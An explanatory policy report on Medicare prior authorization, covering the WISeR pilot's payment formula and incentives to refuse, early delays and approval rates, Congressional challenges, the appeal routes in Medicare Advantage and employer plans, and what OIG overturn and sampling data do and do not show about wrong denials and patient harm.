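Suppose a pain doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection. She sends her notes to Innovaccer, either directly or through the regional contractor that normally handles her Medicare claims. Innovaccer's software may approve the request by itself, but only a clinician with relevant expertise may refuse it. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the company three days to decide, or two if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. Approval is provisional, so Medicare can still reject a claim that doesn't meet its rules.

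If Innovaccer refuses, the doctor can add evidence and resubmit as often as she likes. Each time she resubmits, she can ask for a peer-to-peer call to argue the case with a clinician at the company. She can also give the injection without approval, after warning the patient in writing that Medicare may not pay, and appeal when Medicare rejects the claim.

The doctor doesn't have to ask in advance. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes a second route, in which she treats the patient right away and the regional contractor holds her claim until Innovaccer has reviewed it. The patient gets relief sooner, but the practice has already paid for the staff and supplies, and CMS says these reviews take weeks to months. A large hospital can take that risk on a spinal injection, but a small practice probably can't on a $17,000 implant, so prior authorization for expensive services is officially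 voluntary but mostly unavoidable in practice.

### What a company earns from a refusal

Medicare's regional contractors also check some claims before paying them. According to the Congressional Record (2026), CMS pays the contractors for these checks based on what the work costs. A WISeR company, by contrast, earns money only from refusals and bears the cost of every review itself.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the calculation for a refused request:

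payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × payment rate × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is Medicare's average payment in that area for a visit that includes the service. The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made without WISeR. In CMS's 2025 example, the regional contractors used to reject 3% of claims for a service as medically unnecessary, so CMS lowers the credited savings by 3%. The payment rate is the company's share of the savings, and the quality multiplier reduces the payment if the company's decisions are inaccurate or late. When a company rejects a claim after treatment, CMS starts from what Medicare would have paid on that claim and applies the same three adjustments.

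CMS's summary does not state the payment rate, but three critics of the trial give figures. CCAGW (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste, puts it at 10% to 20%. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records on WISeR, puts it at up to 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25%.

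The example below assumes a rate of 20%, a 3% discount and a perfect quality score. The implant's price is the 2024 average for nerve stimulator services in KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026), and the injection's price is invented. The example also assumes that each clinician review costs the company $50, that software approval costs it almost nothing, and that doctors either succeed on their first resubmission or give up after the first refusal.

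| | Nerve stimulator | Spinal injection |
|---|---|---|
| Average Medicare payment | $17,200 | $600 |
| Savings after the 3% discount | $16,684 | $582 |
| Company's 20% share | $3,337 | $116 |
| Gain if the refusal stands, after one review | $3,287 | $66 |
| Loss if the company reverses it, after two reviews | $100 | $100 |
| Share of refusals that must stand to break even | 3% | 60% |

The company makes a small profit from refusing the stimulator even if doctors overturn 97 of every 100 refusals, but it loses money from refusing the injection unless about 60 of every 100 refusals stand. The incentive to refuse therefore depends heavily on the price of the service. It is strong for implants and may be weak for injections, which far more patients need.

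A successful appeal costs the company a little more than a successful resubmission, because CMS takes back any payment it has already made for that refusal. The company pays no additional fine for the individual case, although a reversal may draw the attention of CMS's auditors.

### CMS's answer to the charge of paying for denial

Critics object that a company paid this way will refuse care that patients need. Before the trial, CMS's actuary warned that the companies would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible," according to the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The newsletter quotes a government document that EFF obtained in its lawsuit.

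CMS replies that it pays only for reductions in wasteful care and that several rules discourage wrongful refusals. A clinician must review every refusal. The company must pay for every resubmission and can be paid only once per patient for a given service. It earns nothing from a refusal that a doctor or patient overturns on appeal. CMS also audits decisions against Medicare's criteria, cuts the pay of companies that score badly and can remove them from the trial.

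These rules differ in strength. The limit of one payment stops a company from billing repeatedly for the same patient, but does not make it more careful about the first refusal. Resubmissions cost the company money, which matters for a $600 injection but hardly at all for a $17,200 implant. Clinicians can stop a bad refusal, but they work for the company that profits from it.

The larger weakness is that many refusals may go uncontested, as Cigna expected with PxDx. The company then keeps the money even if the refusal was wrong, and only an audit would find the mistake.

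CMS therefore has to rely mainly on audits to deter bad decisions, and the penalties attached to them look modest. According to EFF (2026), which cites a CMS reporting guide released in the lawsuit, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. That cut applies to all of a company's payments, so it can outweigh the profit from a few bad decisions. Suppose 1,000 of a company's refusals of stimulators stand, earning it about $3.3 million. A 10% cut would cost it roughly $334,000, and it would need about 110 more refusals to make up the loss. The penalty would deter the company from adding 20 doubtful refusals, but not from adding 300. The threat of removal from the trial would be a stronger deterrent if the company believed CMS would carry it out.

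The formula also does not subtract the cost of the patient's other treatment from the savings CMS credits to the company. If she has surgery or takes pain medication for years because she can't get the injection, Medicare may spend more on her than it saved. CMS says it may track what happens to such patients, including surgery, emergency visits and deaths.

The arrangement costs Medicare little if the companies find no waste, and it gives them more reason to build fast software than hourly pay would. The doctor who requests the injection also earns money if it is approved. But CMS could pay the same fee for each correct decision, whether approval or refusal, and have auditors judge a random sample. This would still reward speed and accuracy without paying a company $3,337 more for a refusal than for an approval.

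### Approval rates in the first months

Early reports suggest that WISeR companies refuse a larger share of requests than Medicare Advantage insurers do. In Texas, Cohere approved about 62% of requests initially and 84% after physician review. The Medicare Policy Initiative, which cites the Washington Post for these figures, notes that Medicare Advantage approval rates often exceed 90%. It doesn't report how many requests were made in Texas, and it cautions that one state's first months may not be typical.

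The comparison is also uneven. The Medicare Advantage figure covers all kinds of care, much of it routine, while CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected waste. Medicare Advantage insurers are much stricter with some services, such as inpatient rehabilitation, than with others. A fair test would compare how often each program approves the same service, such as spinal injections.

The rise from 62% to 84% could mean two things. If 62% is the share of requests the software approved by itself, physicians then approved more than half of the rest, and the process worked much as CMS designed it. If the rest had already been refused and the doctors notified, more than half of those refusals were reversed on a second review. Some of those requests may have arrived without the right documents, because doctors in traditional Medicare had never needed approval for these services before.

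EFF found in the CMS records that two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. EFF doesn't give the total number of requests for the two companies, so their combined refusal rate can't be calculated. Early approvals in Ohio are even weaker evidence about the technology, because Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

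### Delays

The best evidence of delay comes from CMS, which had no obvious reason to make its own trial look bad. Between January and March, it wrote to four of the six companies about their performance. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes the letters, which EFF also obtained.

On February 6, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. On February 27, CMS wrote that Zyter had sent no decision letters to patients or doctors in Arizona. Innovaccer's online portal was still closed after CMS had extended the deadline by a month, and CMS threatened to withhold the company's pay. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned whether the company's pattern of denials followed the program's rules.

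Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others, and that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical reviews. It said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. New systems often start badly, and these letters cover only the first three months of a six-year trial.

Hospitals in Washington were still reporting long waits in April. Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* includes a survey of 16 hospitals by the state's hospital association, which found that procedures that used to take about two weeks now took four to eight. The University of Washington's medical system reported that decisions took 15 to 20 days on average, and that almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections.

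Maria Cantwell is a Democratic senator who opposes WISeR, and the hospitals earn money from the procedures. Her report is also unclear about what it measured. One passage gives four to eight weeks as the time to get approval, but a table gives the same range as the time to complete the procedure. Another table lists "pre-WISeR approval times" of one and three days, although traditional Medicare did not require approval for these services before the trial. Even so, a wait of 15 to 20 days is at least five times CMS's limit, and the hospital system could check that figure against its own records.

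The senator's report also describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with scoliosis and degenerative joint disease. His neurosurgeon recommended a spinal injection in February 2026, and Virtix refused it on March 4. Edgerly was in too much pain to drive or leave the house. He offered to pay for the injection himself, but the clinic would not accept his money while it contested the refusal. Virtix approved the request on March 30, more than seven weeks after the clinic first submitted it, and he could walk again after the injection.

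Under the payment formula, Virtix should earn nothing from Edgerly's case, because it reversed its decision. This safeguard worked as CMS intended, but it did not prevent Edgerly from being housebound for weeks.

Bill Curry had a smaller and probably more common problem. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that the 65-year-old Oklahoma rancher had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval. He went home and returned about a month later for the injection, spending ten hours on the road over the two trips. When the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill out a form about his pain, he didn't go.

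### Fewer procedures, and how much money is at stake

WISeR seems to have reduced the number of procedures. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Relative to the other states, spinal injections fell by about 110 a month (15%) in each WISeR state, and the other WISeR services fell by about 56 a month (19.5%), according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Over six months, that comes to roughly 6,000 fewer procedures across the six states in the records they studied.

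The comparison with other states should remove the effect of national changes. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the researchers saw no significant change in the use of services that did not yet need approval, which makes WISeR the likely cause. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, funded the study. Neither CMS nor the companies appear to have taken part.

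Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall could come from refusals, backlogs, and doctors no longer proposing procedures they expected to be refused. If backlogs were the main cause, the numbers should recover as the companies catch up. Researchers could also follow patients who missed an injection to see how many later needed surgery or stronger painkillers.

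The savings may be smaller than the trial's original target suggests. KFF found that traditional Medicare spent $12.3 billion on WISeR services nationwide in 2024, and that skin substitutes accounted for 83% of it. Their average price per service had risen from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. Prior authorization can prevent unnecessary use of skin substitutes, but it doesn't lower their price.

In January 2026, CMS set a national rate for skin substitutes of about $127 per square centimeter, replacing an average price of $1,470. It expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90%, far more than WISeR could achieve in six states. The lower rate also reduces what a company would earn by refusing one skin substitute, from about $4,100 to roughly $400 under the assumptions used above. CMS's original design for WISeR adjusts the benchmark for current prices, which should prevent the companies from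 collecting a share of the savings from the price cut.

Excluding skin substitutes, the WISeR services cost about $2 billion nationally in 2024. About a fifth of the patients who used WISeR services lived in the six states, so those states may account for some $400 million of that. If spending there fell by 15% to 20%, Medicare would save perhaps $60 million to $80 million a year, before paying the companies or covering other treatment. Medicare spent the most on patients who had skin substitutes, but they made up only 9% of the patients who received a WISeR service in 2024, while 86% had some kind of orthopedic pain treatment.

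### Exemptions for doctors with high approval rates

CMS plans to exempt some doctors from review, which is called gold carding. In its 2025 design, a doctor qualifies if the company approves at least 90% of her requests over an assessment period. She then needs no prior authorization or review before payment, but CMS checks her claims from time to time and can withdraw the exemption. CMS said it would start the program during 2026.

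Exempting a doctor from review saves work when reviews of their requests find few problems. If 95 of a doctor's 100 patients clearly qualify for an injection, reviewing all of them delays 95 people to catch five doubtful cases. The chance of an exemption also gives other doctors a reason to learn the criteria and document their cases properly. In Texas, even the higher average approval rate of 84% was below the threshold, so many doctors there would have had to improve to qualify.

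The exemption is less reliable for doctors who submit few requests. A doctor whose requests deserve approval only 80% of the time would have about a 38% chance of reaching the 90% threshold by luck if CMS judged her on ten requests, but less than a 1% chance if it judged her on 100. A doctor with good judgment who submits few requests could also miss the threshold, because two refusals out of ten would be enough.

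The company's financial interest could also affect who qualifies for an exemption, because qualifying depends on the company's own decisions. A doctor with 45 approvals out of 50 requests has a rate of exactly 90%, and one more refusal would lower that to 88%. If she implants nerve stimulators, the company has a reason to keep reviewing her, since even a few refusals a year are worth thousands of dollars. It may prefer that a doctor who gives cheap injections be exempt, because approving her requests earns it nothing. CMS could remove the conflict by basing exemptions on its own audit of each doctor's requests.

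### The attempts to end the trial

Opposition in Congress began before the launch. In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment to block spending on WISeR, but Congress left the amendment out of the spending law that the president signed in February 2026.

On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that WISeR is a rule under the Congressional Review Act, partly because it places new requirements on doctors. This gave opponents another way to challenge it. Agencies must send rules to Congress before the rules take effect, and CMS had not sent this one. Hanson quotes GAO's finding that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. CMS's rules still require a Medicare contractor to reject the final claim, but a doctor who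 doesn't go ahead with the care after a refusal never submits one.

GAO's opinion left the trial in place but let members of Congress propose a repeal that the Senate could pass by a simple majority. Senator Ron Wyden and two House Democrats introduced resolutions on May 20. In June, Democrats also asked CMS for more data on the trial (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up Wyden's resolution.

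The parties are less divided on this issue than that vote suggests. A month earlier, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or any similar program in traditional Medicare. The bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the trial running.

CMS may extend WISeR to more services and regions. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF shows that officials considered adding air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans in later years. Some of these services are urgent, but CMS had justified its first list partly by excluding urgent care. A three-week backlog would harm a patient waiting for chemotherapy far more than one waiting for a knee operation.

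The temporary spending law expires on December 11, 2026, and opponents could use the next spending law to cut off WISeR's funds. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027. They could then pass a repeal more easily, but it would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

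## What happens when the clinician appeals

A doctor whose request fails under WISeR can resubmit it any number of times. In Medicare Advantage, appeals of a denial follow a fixed sequence, and there is a separate, much faster appeal for when the insurer is about to stop paying for a stay. The woman with the broken hip would have used the slower sequence if her insurer had refused to approve her admission to the nursing facility. She needs the fast appeal on day 15, when she receives notice that payment will end on day 17.

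### The call between doctors

The quickest way for the treating doctor to contest a refusal is a peer-to-peer call with the insurer's medical director. Federal rules don't require insurers to offer one, so each insurer decides when it will take a call and how long the doctor has to request it. A call helps most when the file is missing a relevant fact. The facility's doctor can mention the three steps at the front door, and the medical director may reverse the refusal during the call. The therapist knows the most about those steps, but many insurers accept calls only from a physician or another prescriber.

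The doctor's phone call is not a formal appeal, and the deadline for filing one still runs from the date on the notice. Later reviewers may have no record of what she said, so she should send the same facts in writing.

### From the insurer to a judge

The table gives the formal stages for a Medicare Advantage member whose insurer refuses care that she has not yet received.

| Stage | Who decides | Time to ask | Time to decide |
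|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | A physician at the insurer who took no part in the denial | 65 days from the date on the notice | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 30 days |
| Independent review | A company that works for CMS | No request needed | 72 hours if urgent, otherwise 30 days |
| Hearing | An administrative law judge in the health department | 60 days after the reviewer's decision arrives | Often months |
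| Further review | The Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal court | 60 days at each step | Months or years |

The treating doctor can request the reconsideration without becoming the patient's representative, as long as the doctor tells the patient. A physical therapist can't do this without the doctor's help or a signed form from the patient. If the doctor states that waiting could seriously endanger the patient's health or ability to regain maximum function, the insurer must treat the appeal as urgent. That statement is important in rehabilitation, where an answer after 30 days may come too late to be useful.

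An insurer that upholds any part of its denial must itself send the case to the independent reviewer. This is the first stage where someone who doesn't work for the insurer decides. A patient who loses there can go on to the judge if at least about $200 is at stake, but an insurer that loses cannot ask for a hearing.

### The fast appeal when payment is about to end

For a stay already under way, the woman can appeal directly to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside reviewer that CMS pays to check the care Medicare patients receive. She, or someone she has authorized, must contact it by noon on day 16. The insurer has until the end of that day to explain in detail why it thinks her coverage should stop, and the facility sends its records. The organization normally decides by the end of day 17.

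The therapist therefore has about a day to supply her evidence. She could record how many steps the woman tried that morning, how much help she needed and whether anyone at home can give it.

If the woman loses, she may owe the facility for every day she stays after payment ends. She has 60 days to ask the same organization to reconsider, and it must answer within 14 days. After that, she can ask for a hearing before a judge. Since 2025, patients have kept the right to appeal even after they go home.

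If the patient wins, payment continues, but the insurer can reassess her and send a new notice soon afterward. *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, reproduces a 2026 letter in which two senators asked Humana how many members had won such an appeal and then received another notice, and how long the insurer had waited before sending it. The senators sent similar letters to UnitedHealthcare and CVS. The answers would show how often families who win an appeal have to start another within days.

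### Employer and state-regulated plans

A 60-year-old with the same injury and an employer plan has 180 days to appeal. The plan must give the appeal to someone who neither made the first decision nor works under the person who did. That reviewer must not defer to the first decision. The plan has 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal and generally 30 days to decide any other appeal about care the patient has not yet received.

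If the plan still refuses, an independent review organization can overrule it, and the decision binds the plan. Most self-insured plans must offer this review too, although state laws on AI don't apply to them. State-regulated policies usually go through the state's own process. The review covers disputes about medical judgment, so it won't help a patient whose contract excludes the service. It takes up to 45 days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

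Unlike in Medicare Advantage, the patient has to request the outside review, usually within four months. Nick van Terheyden, who appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for his vitamin D test, won only because he kept appealing until this stage.

Employer plans have no direct equivalent of the Quality Improvement Organization. If a plan cuts short a period of care it has already approved, it must warn the patient early enough for her to appeal and generally keep paying until it decides the appeal. If the approved period runs out, extra days count as a new request. If that request is urgent and arrives at least 24 hours before the approval expires, the plan must answer within 24 hours.

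### How many patients appeal, and how many win

On June 11, 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) published two studies of prior authorization for post-acute care. The studies covered June 2024 requests to 19 parent companies of Medicare Advantage plans, which had 29.3 million members, about 86% of all Medicare Advantage enrollees, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

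HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities. Insurers denied 12% of requests, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23% by company. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers more expensive facilities. Insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. According to KFF, patients appealed 31% of denials for rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care.

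Applying these rates to 1,000 requests of each kind gives the following approximate numbers.

| For every 1,000 requests | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 120 | 540 | 650 |
| Appeals | 22 | 167 | 234 |
| Reversals | 20 | 72 | 84 |
| Denials that nobody appealed | 98 | 373 | 416 |
| Reversals as a share of all denials | 17% | 13% | 13% |

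The overturn rate of appeals for skilled nursing is more than twice the rate for the other facilities, but insurers reversed a similar share of all denials in each group because skilled nursing patients filed relatively few appeals, though they won almost all of them. For every 20 skilled nursing patients whose denials were reversed, about 98 did not appeal.

Healthcare Dive reported that UnitedHealth largely drove the 95% figure because it received 42% of the skilled nursing appeals and reversed 99.7% of those denials. But the other 18 insurers together must have reversed about 92% to produce that average, so UnitedHealth's practice doesn't explain most of it. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People* gives rates of 98.2% for Aetna and 92.1% for Humana. Overturn rates for rehabilitation varied far more among insurers, from 14% to 86%.

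Medicare Advantage patients appeal only 11.5% of prior authorization denials of all kinds, according to a KFF finding cited by Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026). Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* cites KFF's 2025 analysis, which found that 82% of appeals succeed. Yaver adds that older patients with cognitive decline may be unable to appeal, leaving it to relatives already dealing with a medical crisis.

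The wait may also discourage appeals. Decisions on the skilled nursing appeals took six days on average, and 17% took ten days or more, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*. The average is twice the limit for an urgent appeal, so many families probably filed standard appeals, perhaps without knowing that a doctor's statement could have shortened the wait.

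Insurers initially refused 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. LeadingAge, which represents nonprofit nursing homes and other services for older people, reports that some insurers thought these residents could return to their usual nursing home and get occasional therapy there. That may sometimes be right for a resident with severe dementia. It could also be a way to avoid paying for a stay that Medicare covers, and the denial rate doesn't show how often each is the case.

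### What a reversal proves

America's Health Insurance Plans, the insurers' trade association, objected that the studies didn't separate medical refusals from those made for administrative reasons, such as a missing document or an out-of-network facility. Its spokesman, Chris Bond, told Connole that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider later supplied information missing from the original request. He also cited an older HHS OIG estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary.

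The estimate is a good reason to check rehabilitation requests carefully, but it doesn't help explain why insurers reversed nearly all the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. Missing documents might explain the reversals, in which case some of the original denials were reasonable given the evidence the insurer had. But an insurer that repeatedly denies requests for lack of a document, then approves them once it arrives, could ask for the document first.

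A patient's condition can also change between the denial and the appeal. And an insurer may reverse a denial it still believes was correct. If it upholds the denial, the case goes to the independent reviewer, and KFF notes that losing there hurts the plan's star rating, the quality score that CMS publishes. When only 18% of patients appeal, reversing every appealed denial may cost less than defending them. The 95% therefore partly reflects how willing insurers are to defend their denials.

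The overturn rate covers only the denials that patients choose to appeal, so it does not measure the error rate across all denials, even if every reversal corrected a real mistake. In the table, two invented insurers each issue 1,000 denials, receive 180 appeals and reverse 171, so both have an overturn rate of 95%.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 200 | 950 |
| Wrong denials that patients appeal and the insurer reverses | 171 | 171 |
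| Correct denials | 800 | 50 |
| Correct denials that patients appeal and the insurer upholds | 9 | 9 |
| Error rate among all denials | 20% | 95% |

Insurer A's patients are very good at spotting mistakes, and appeal 86% of the wrong denials but only about 1% of the correct ones. Insurer B's patients appeal 18% of each. Real patients are probably somewhere in between. A doctor can often tell when a denial is weak and will put more effort into fighting it, but few hospitals could pursue 86% of all wrong denials. So the error rate for skilled nursing is probably well below 95%, though we can't tell from the appeals data by how much.

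Yaver suggested requiring insurers to explain each reversal. If the explanations showed whether the insurer had misread the notes, received a new document or learned that the patient's condition had worsened, regulators could distinguish bad decisions from incomplete requests. The explanations would not cover denials that nobody appealed.

### The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict

The 90% error rate in *Lokken* comes from the patients' allegation that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures are right, about two of every 1,000 denials are appealed, and the 90% rate applies only to those two. The other 998 could be mostly right or mostly wrong.

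Another problem with the figure is that a denial can be wrong even when the forecast is sound. Suppose patients like the woman with the broken hip go home after 16 days on average. A forecast of 16 days may then be as good as anyone could make from her age and diagnosis, but ending payment on day 17 would be a mistake if she still needed daily therapy. Conversely, if a patient stays ten days longer than forecast only because her family can't find a home aide, the forecast was wrong but the insurer may be right to stop paying for skilled care.

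HHS OIG's results for naviHealth seem to support the patients' claim. naviHealth handled half of the skilled nursing requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. LeadingAge blames naviHealth's algorithm for these mistakes.

But these were requests for admission in June 2024. According to Allysia Druga's sworn declaration, naviHealth had stopped running nH Predict reports for such requests more than a year earlier. If that is true, the 97% is not evidence about the tool. Even if the declaration is wrong, the figure can't separate the software's influence from the decisions of naviHealth's staff, and it covers only the denials that were appealed.

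naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports. Both rates were higher than those of insurers' own staff and other contractors. Druga swore that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for these hospitals at all. If she is right, something else made naviHealth stricter there, such as its criteria, its reviewers or a harder mix of cases, and the same thing may explain its stricter decisions on nursing admissions. In TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests*, HHS OIG suggests that contractors and the insurers that hire them may have different policies or interpret Medicare's rules differently.

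The 2026 studies covered only the first request for admission. Later requests to continue the stay would be a better place to look for the forecast's effect, and LeadingAge says nursing facilities typically submit two to four of them per patient.

### Checking a random sample of denials

An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), measured wrong denials without relying on appeals. It randomly sampled 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued between June 1 and 7, 2019. Pandya reports that 247 of them were eligible. Coding experts compared each request with Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the medical records where the answer depended on clinical judgment. If a physician thought the patient needed the service, or was unsure, a panel of three physicians discussed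 the case and decided together.

An estimated 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's rules. Given the sample's size, the true share could easily be about four percentage points higher or lower. Across the 15 insurers, 13% comes to roughly 1,600 wrongly denied requests in one week.

Insurers based some of these refusals on criteria that Medicare doesn't have. One insurer denied a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, and the insurer allowed only one such device in that time. In other cases, the insurer said documents were missing when the file already contained enough evidence. America's Health Insurance Plans is right that missing documents lead to denials, but sometimes the insurer has overlooked documents or asked for more than it needs.

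For every 1,000 denials in the sample, about 130 were wrong. Insurers reversed about 30 of these within three months and left about 100 in place. They reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed. In one of these cases, the insurer had refused a nursing facility and offered care at home to a patient with a skin infection and bedsores who could stand for only a few minutes.

The 13% may be somewhat low. A single physician could confirm a denial, but the panel had to agree before finding that the insurer was wrong. The reviewers also had only the records that insurers sent them. But HHS OIG couldn't say that each of these denials broke the rules, because CMS then let insurers add some criteria of their own and hadn't clearly explained which ones. The 2023 coverage rule has since narrowed insurers' freedom to add criteria.

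The 13% can't be applied directly to nursing admissions in 2024, because the sample included every kind of service, from scans to injections, and predates both the new rule and naviHealth's work for UnitedHealthcare. If 13% of the 120 skilled nursing denials in the earlier example were wrong, that would be about 16, fewer than the 20 that insurers reversed. The difference could plausibly be because insurers make more mistakes on nursing admissions than on other services, or because some of the reversed denials were correct based on the original file.

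TechTarget reports that HHS OIG plans to review a sample of post-acute case files in depth. If it chooses denials at random, including those that nobody appealed, it could estimate the error rate for nursing admissions directly. For each case, the reviewers should check whether the request met Medicare's rules on the evidence the insurer had, and whether it would have met them with the patient's full record. If the request passes only the second test, the denial points to poor paperwork, but if it passes both, the insurer made a mistake.

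A sample of approvals would also help, because an insurer that approves almost everything will rarely deny anyone wrongly but may pay for a lot of unneeded care. To learn about nH Predict, researchers would need to sample notices that ended payment for a stay and record each patient's forecast. They could then see whether reviewers found mistakes more often when the insurer stopped paying close to the forecast date.

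More detailed reporting won't answer these questions by itself, because someone still has to read the files. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect data by plan and type of service, and expects to require such data starting in 2027. In July, the House Ways and Means Committee approved a bill to make insurers' use of prior authorization more transparent, according to Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. Counts of denials and appeals would help regulators decide where to look.

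Insurers could measure their own error rates by having outside doctors review a random sample of denials. A sample of 400 would give an error rate accurate to within about five percentage points. If two doctors each spent 15 minutes on every file, at $200 an hour, their time would cost $40,000. UnitedHealth published a review in November 2026 that found minor problems in how UnitedHealthcare develops its medical policies, but *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) points out that the review didn't examine how staff apply them.

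## What wrong decisions do to patients

A count of wrong denials doesn't show how much harm they do. If the insurer wrongly stops paying for the woman with the broken hip on day 17, she might go home and fall on the three steps at her front door. Her daughter might have to take leave from work to look after her. Or she might recover just as well at home. If the insurer had refused to cover her admission to the facility, she could have waited in the hospital for days or gone without rehabilitation. Researchers have studied all these outcomes, but only some of their methods can show that a denial or a review requirement caused the harm.

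### Care that patients never receive

The best causal evidence comes from prescription drugs. Medicare assigns many low-income members to a drug plan at random, and the plans differ in which drugs need prior authorization. Zarek Brot-Goldberg and colleagues used these assignments in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (2023). Because the plans were assigned at random, patients' health can't explain the differences in what they took. Prior authorization reduced the use of restricted drugs by 26.8%. About half of the affected patients took a related drug instead, and the other half took no substitute.

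Of every 1,000 patients who would otherwise have taken a restricted drug, about 270 did not get it, and about 135 of those got no substitute. Insurers refused some of these patients, but others probably never had a request submitted, because their doctor avoided the paperwork or they gave up. The restrictions saved about $96 in drug spending per member per year and cost about $10 in paperwork. The researchers estimated the value of the drugs patients went without from what patients would have paid for them, so the results don't show how many of the 135 became sicker, and some may have been better off without the drug.

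The evidence for nursing and rehabilitation is weaker. In HHS OIG's 2022 sample, insurers wrongly let about 10% of denials stand, but the reviewers judged the files and did not follow the patients. *Medicare-Covered Services Near the End of Life* covers 654,007 people in the last six months of their lives. Among those who left a hospital alive, Medicare Advantage members were 5.2 percentage points less likely than people in traditional Medicare to go to a rehabilitation or nursing facility, 1.1 points more likely to go home with no care, and 1.2 points more likely to go home with hospice care. Medicare Advantage may not have caused these differences, because people choose their type of Medicare and some dying patients prefer to be at home.

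### Care that arrives late

In its 2026 reports, as quoted by Henry, HHS OIG links longer waits for inpatient rehabilitation after a brain injury to less recovery and a greater need for care later. It also warns that extra days in the hospital expose patients to infections and falls. Patients with complicated injuries may account for part of the link, because they are harder to place and would recover less even without a long wait.

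Hospital stays have lengthened more under Medicare Advantage than under traditional Medicare. AHA summarizes a study of more than 89 million stays, in which the average rose from 6 to 7.1 days under Medicare Advantage between 2017 and 2023, and from 5.8 to 6.3 days under traditional Medicare. The researchers estimated that this added 1.8 million hospital days in 2022. AJMC (2025) reports that the increase was largest among patients who went on to skilled nursing facilities.

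The pattern fits what hospitals say about waiting for insurers' approval, but the researchers said limited networks of nursing facilities could also be a cause. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that Medicare Advantage members waited two to nine days longer in the hospital before post-acute care. LeadingAge notes that NORC did not examine whether prior authorization explained the longer wait.

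### What physicians report

Physicians see some of the harm that hospital and billing records miss. In the AMA's 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians, 95% reported that prior authorization delayed necessary care, 79% reported that patients abandoned treatment because of authorization problems, and 26% linked prior authorization to a serious adverse event, such as a hospitalization, permanent impairment or death.

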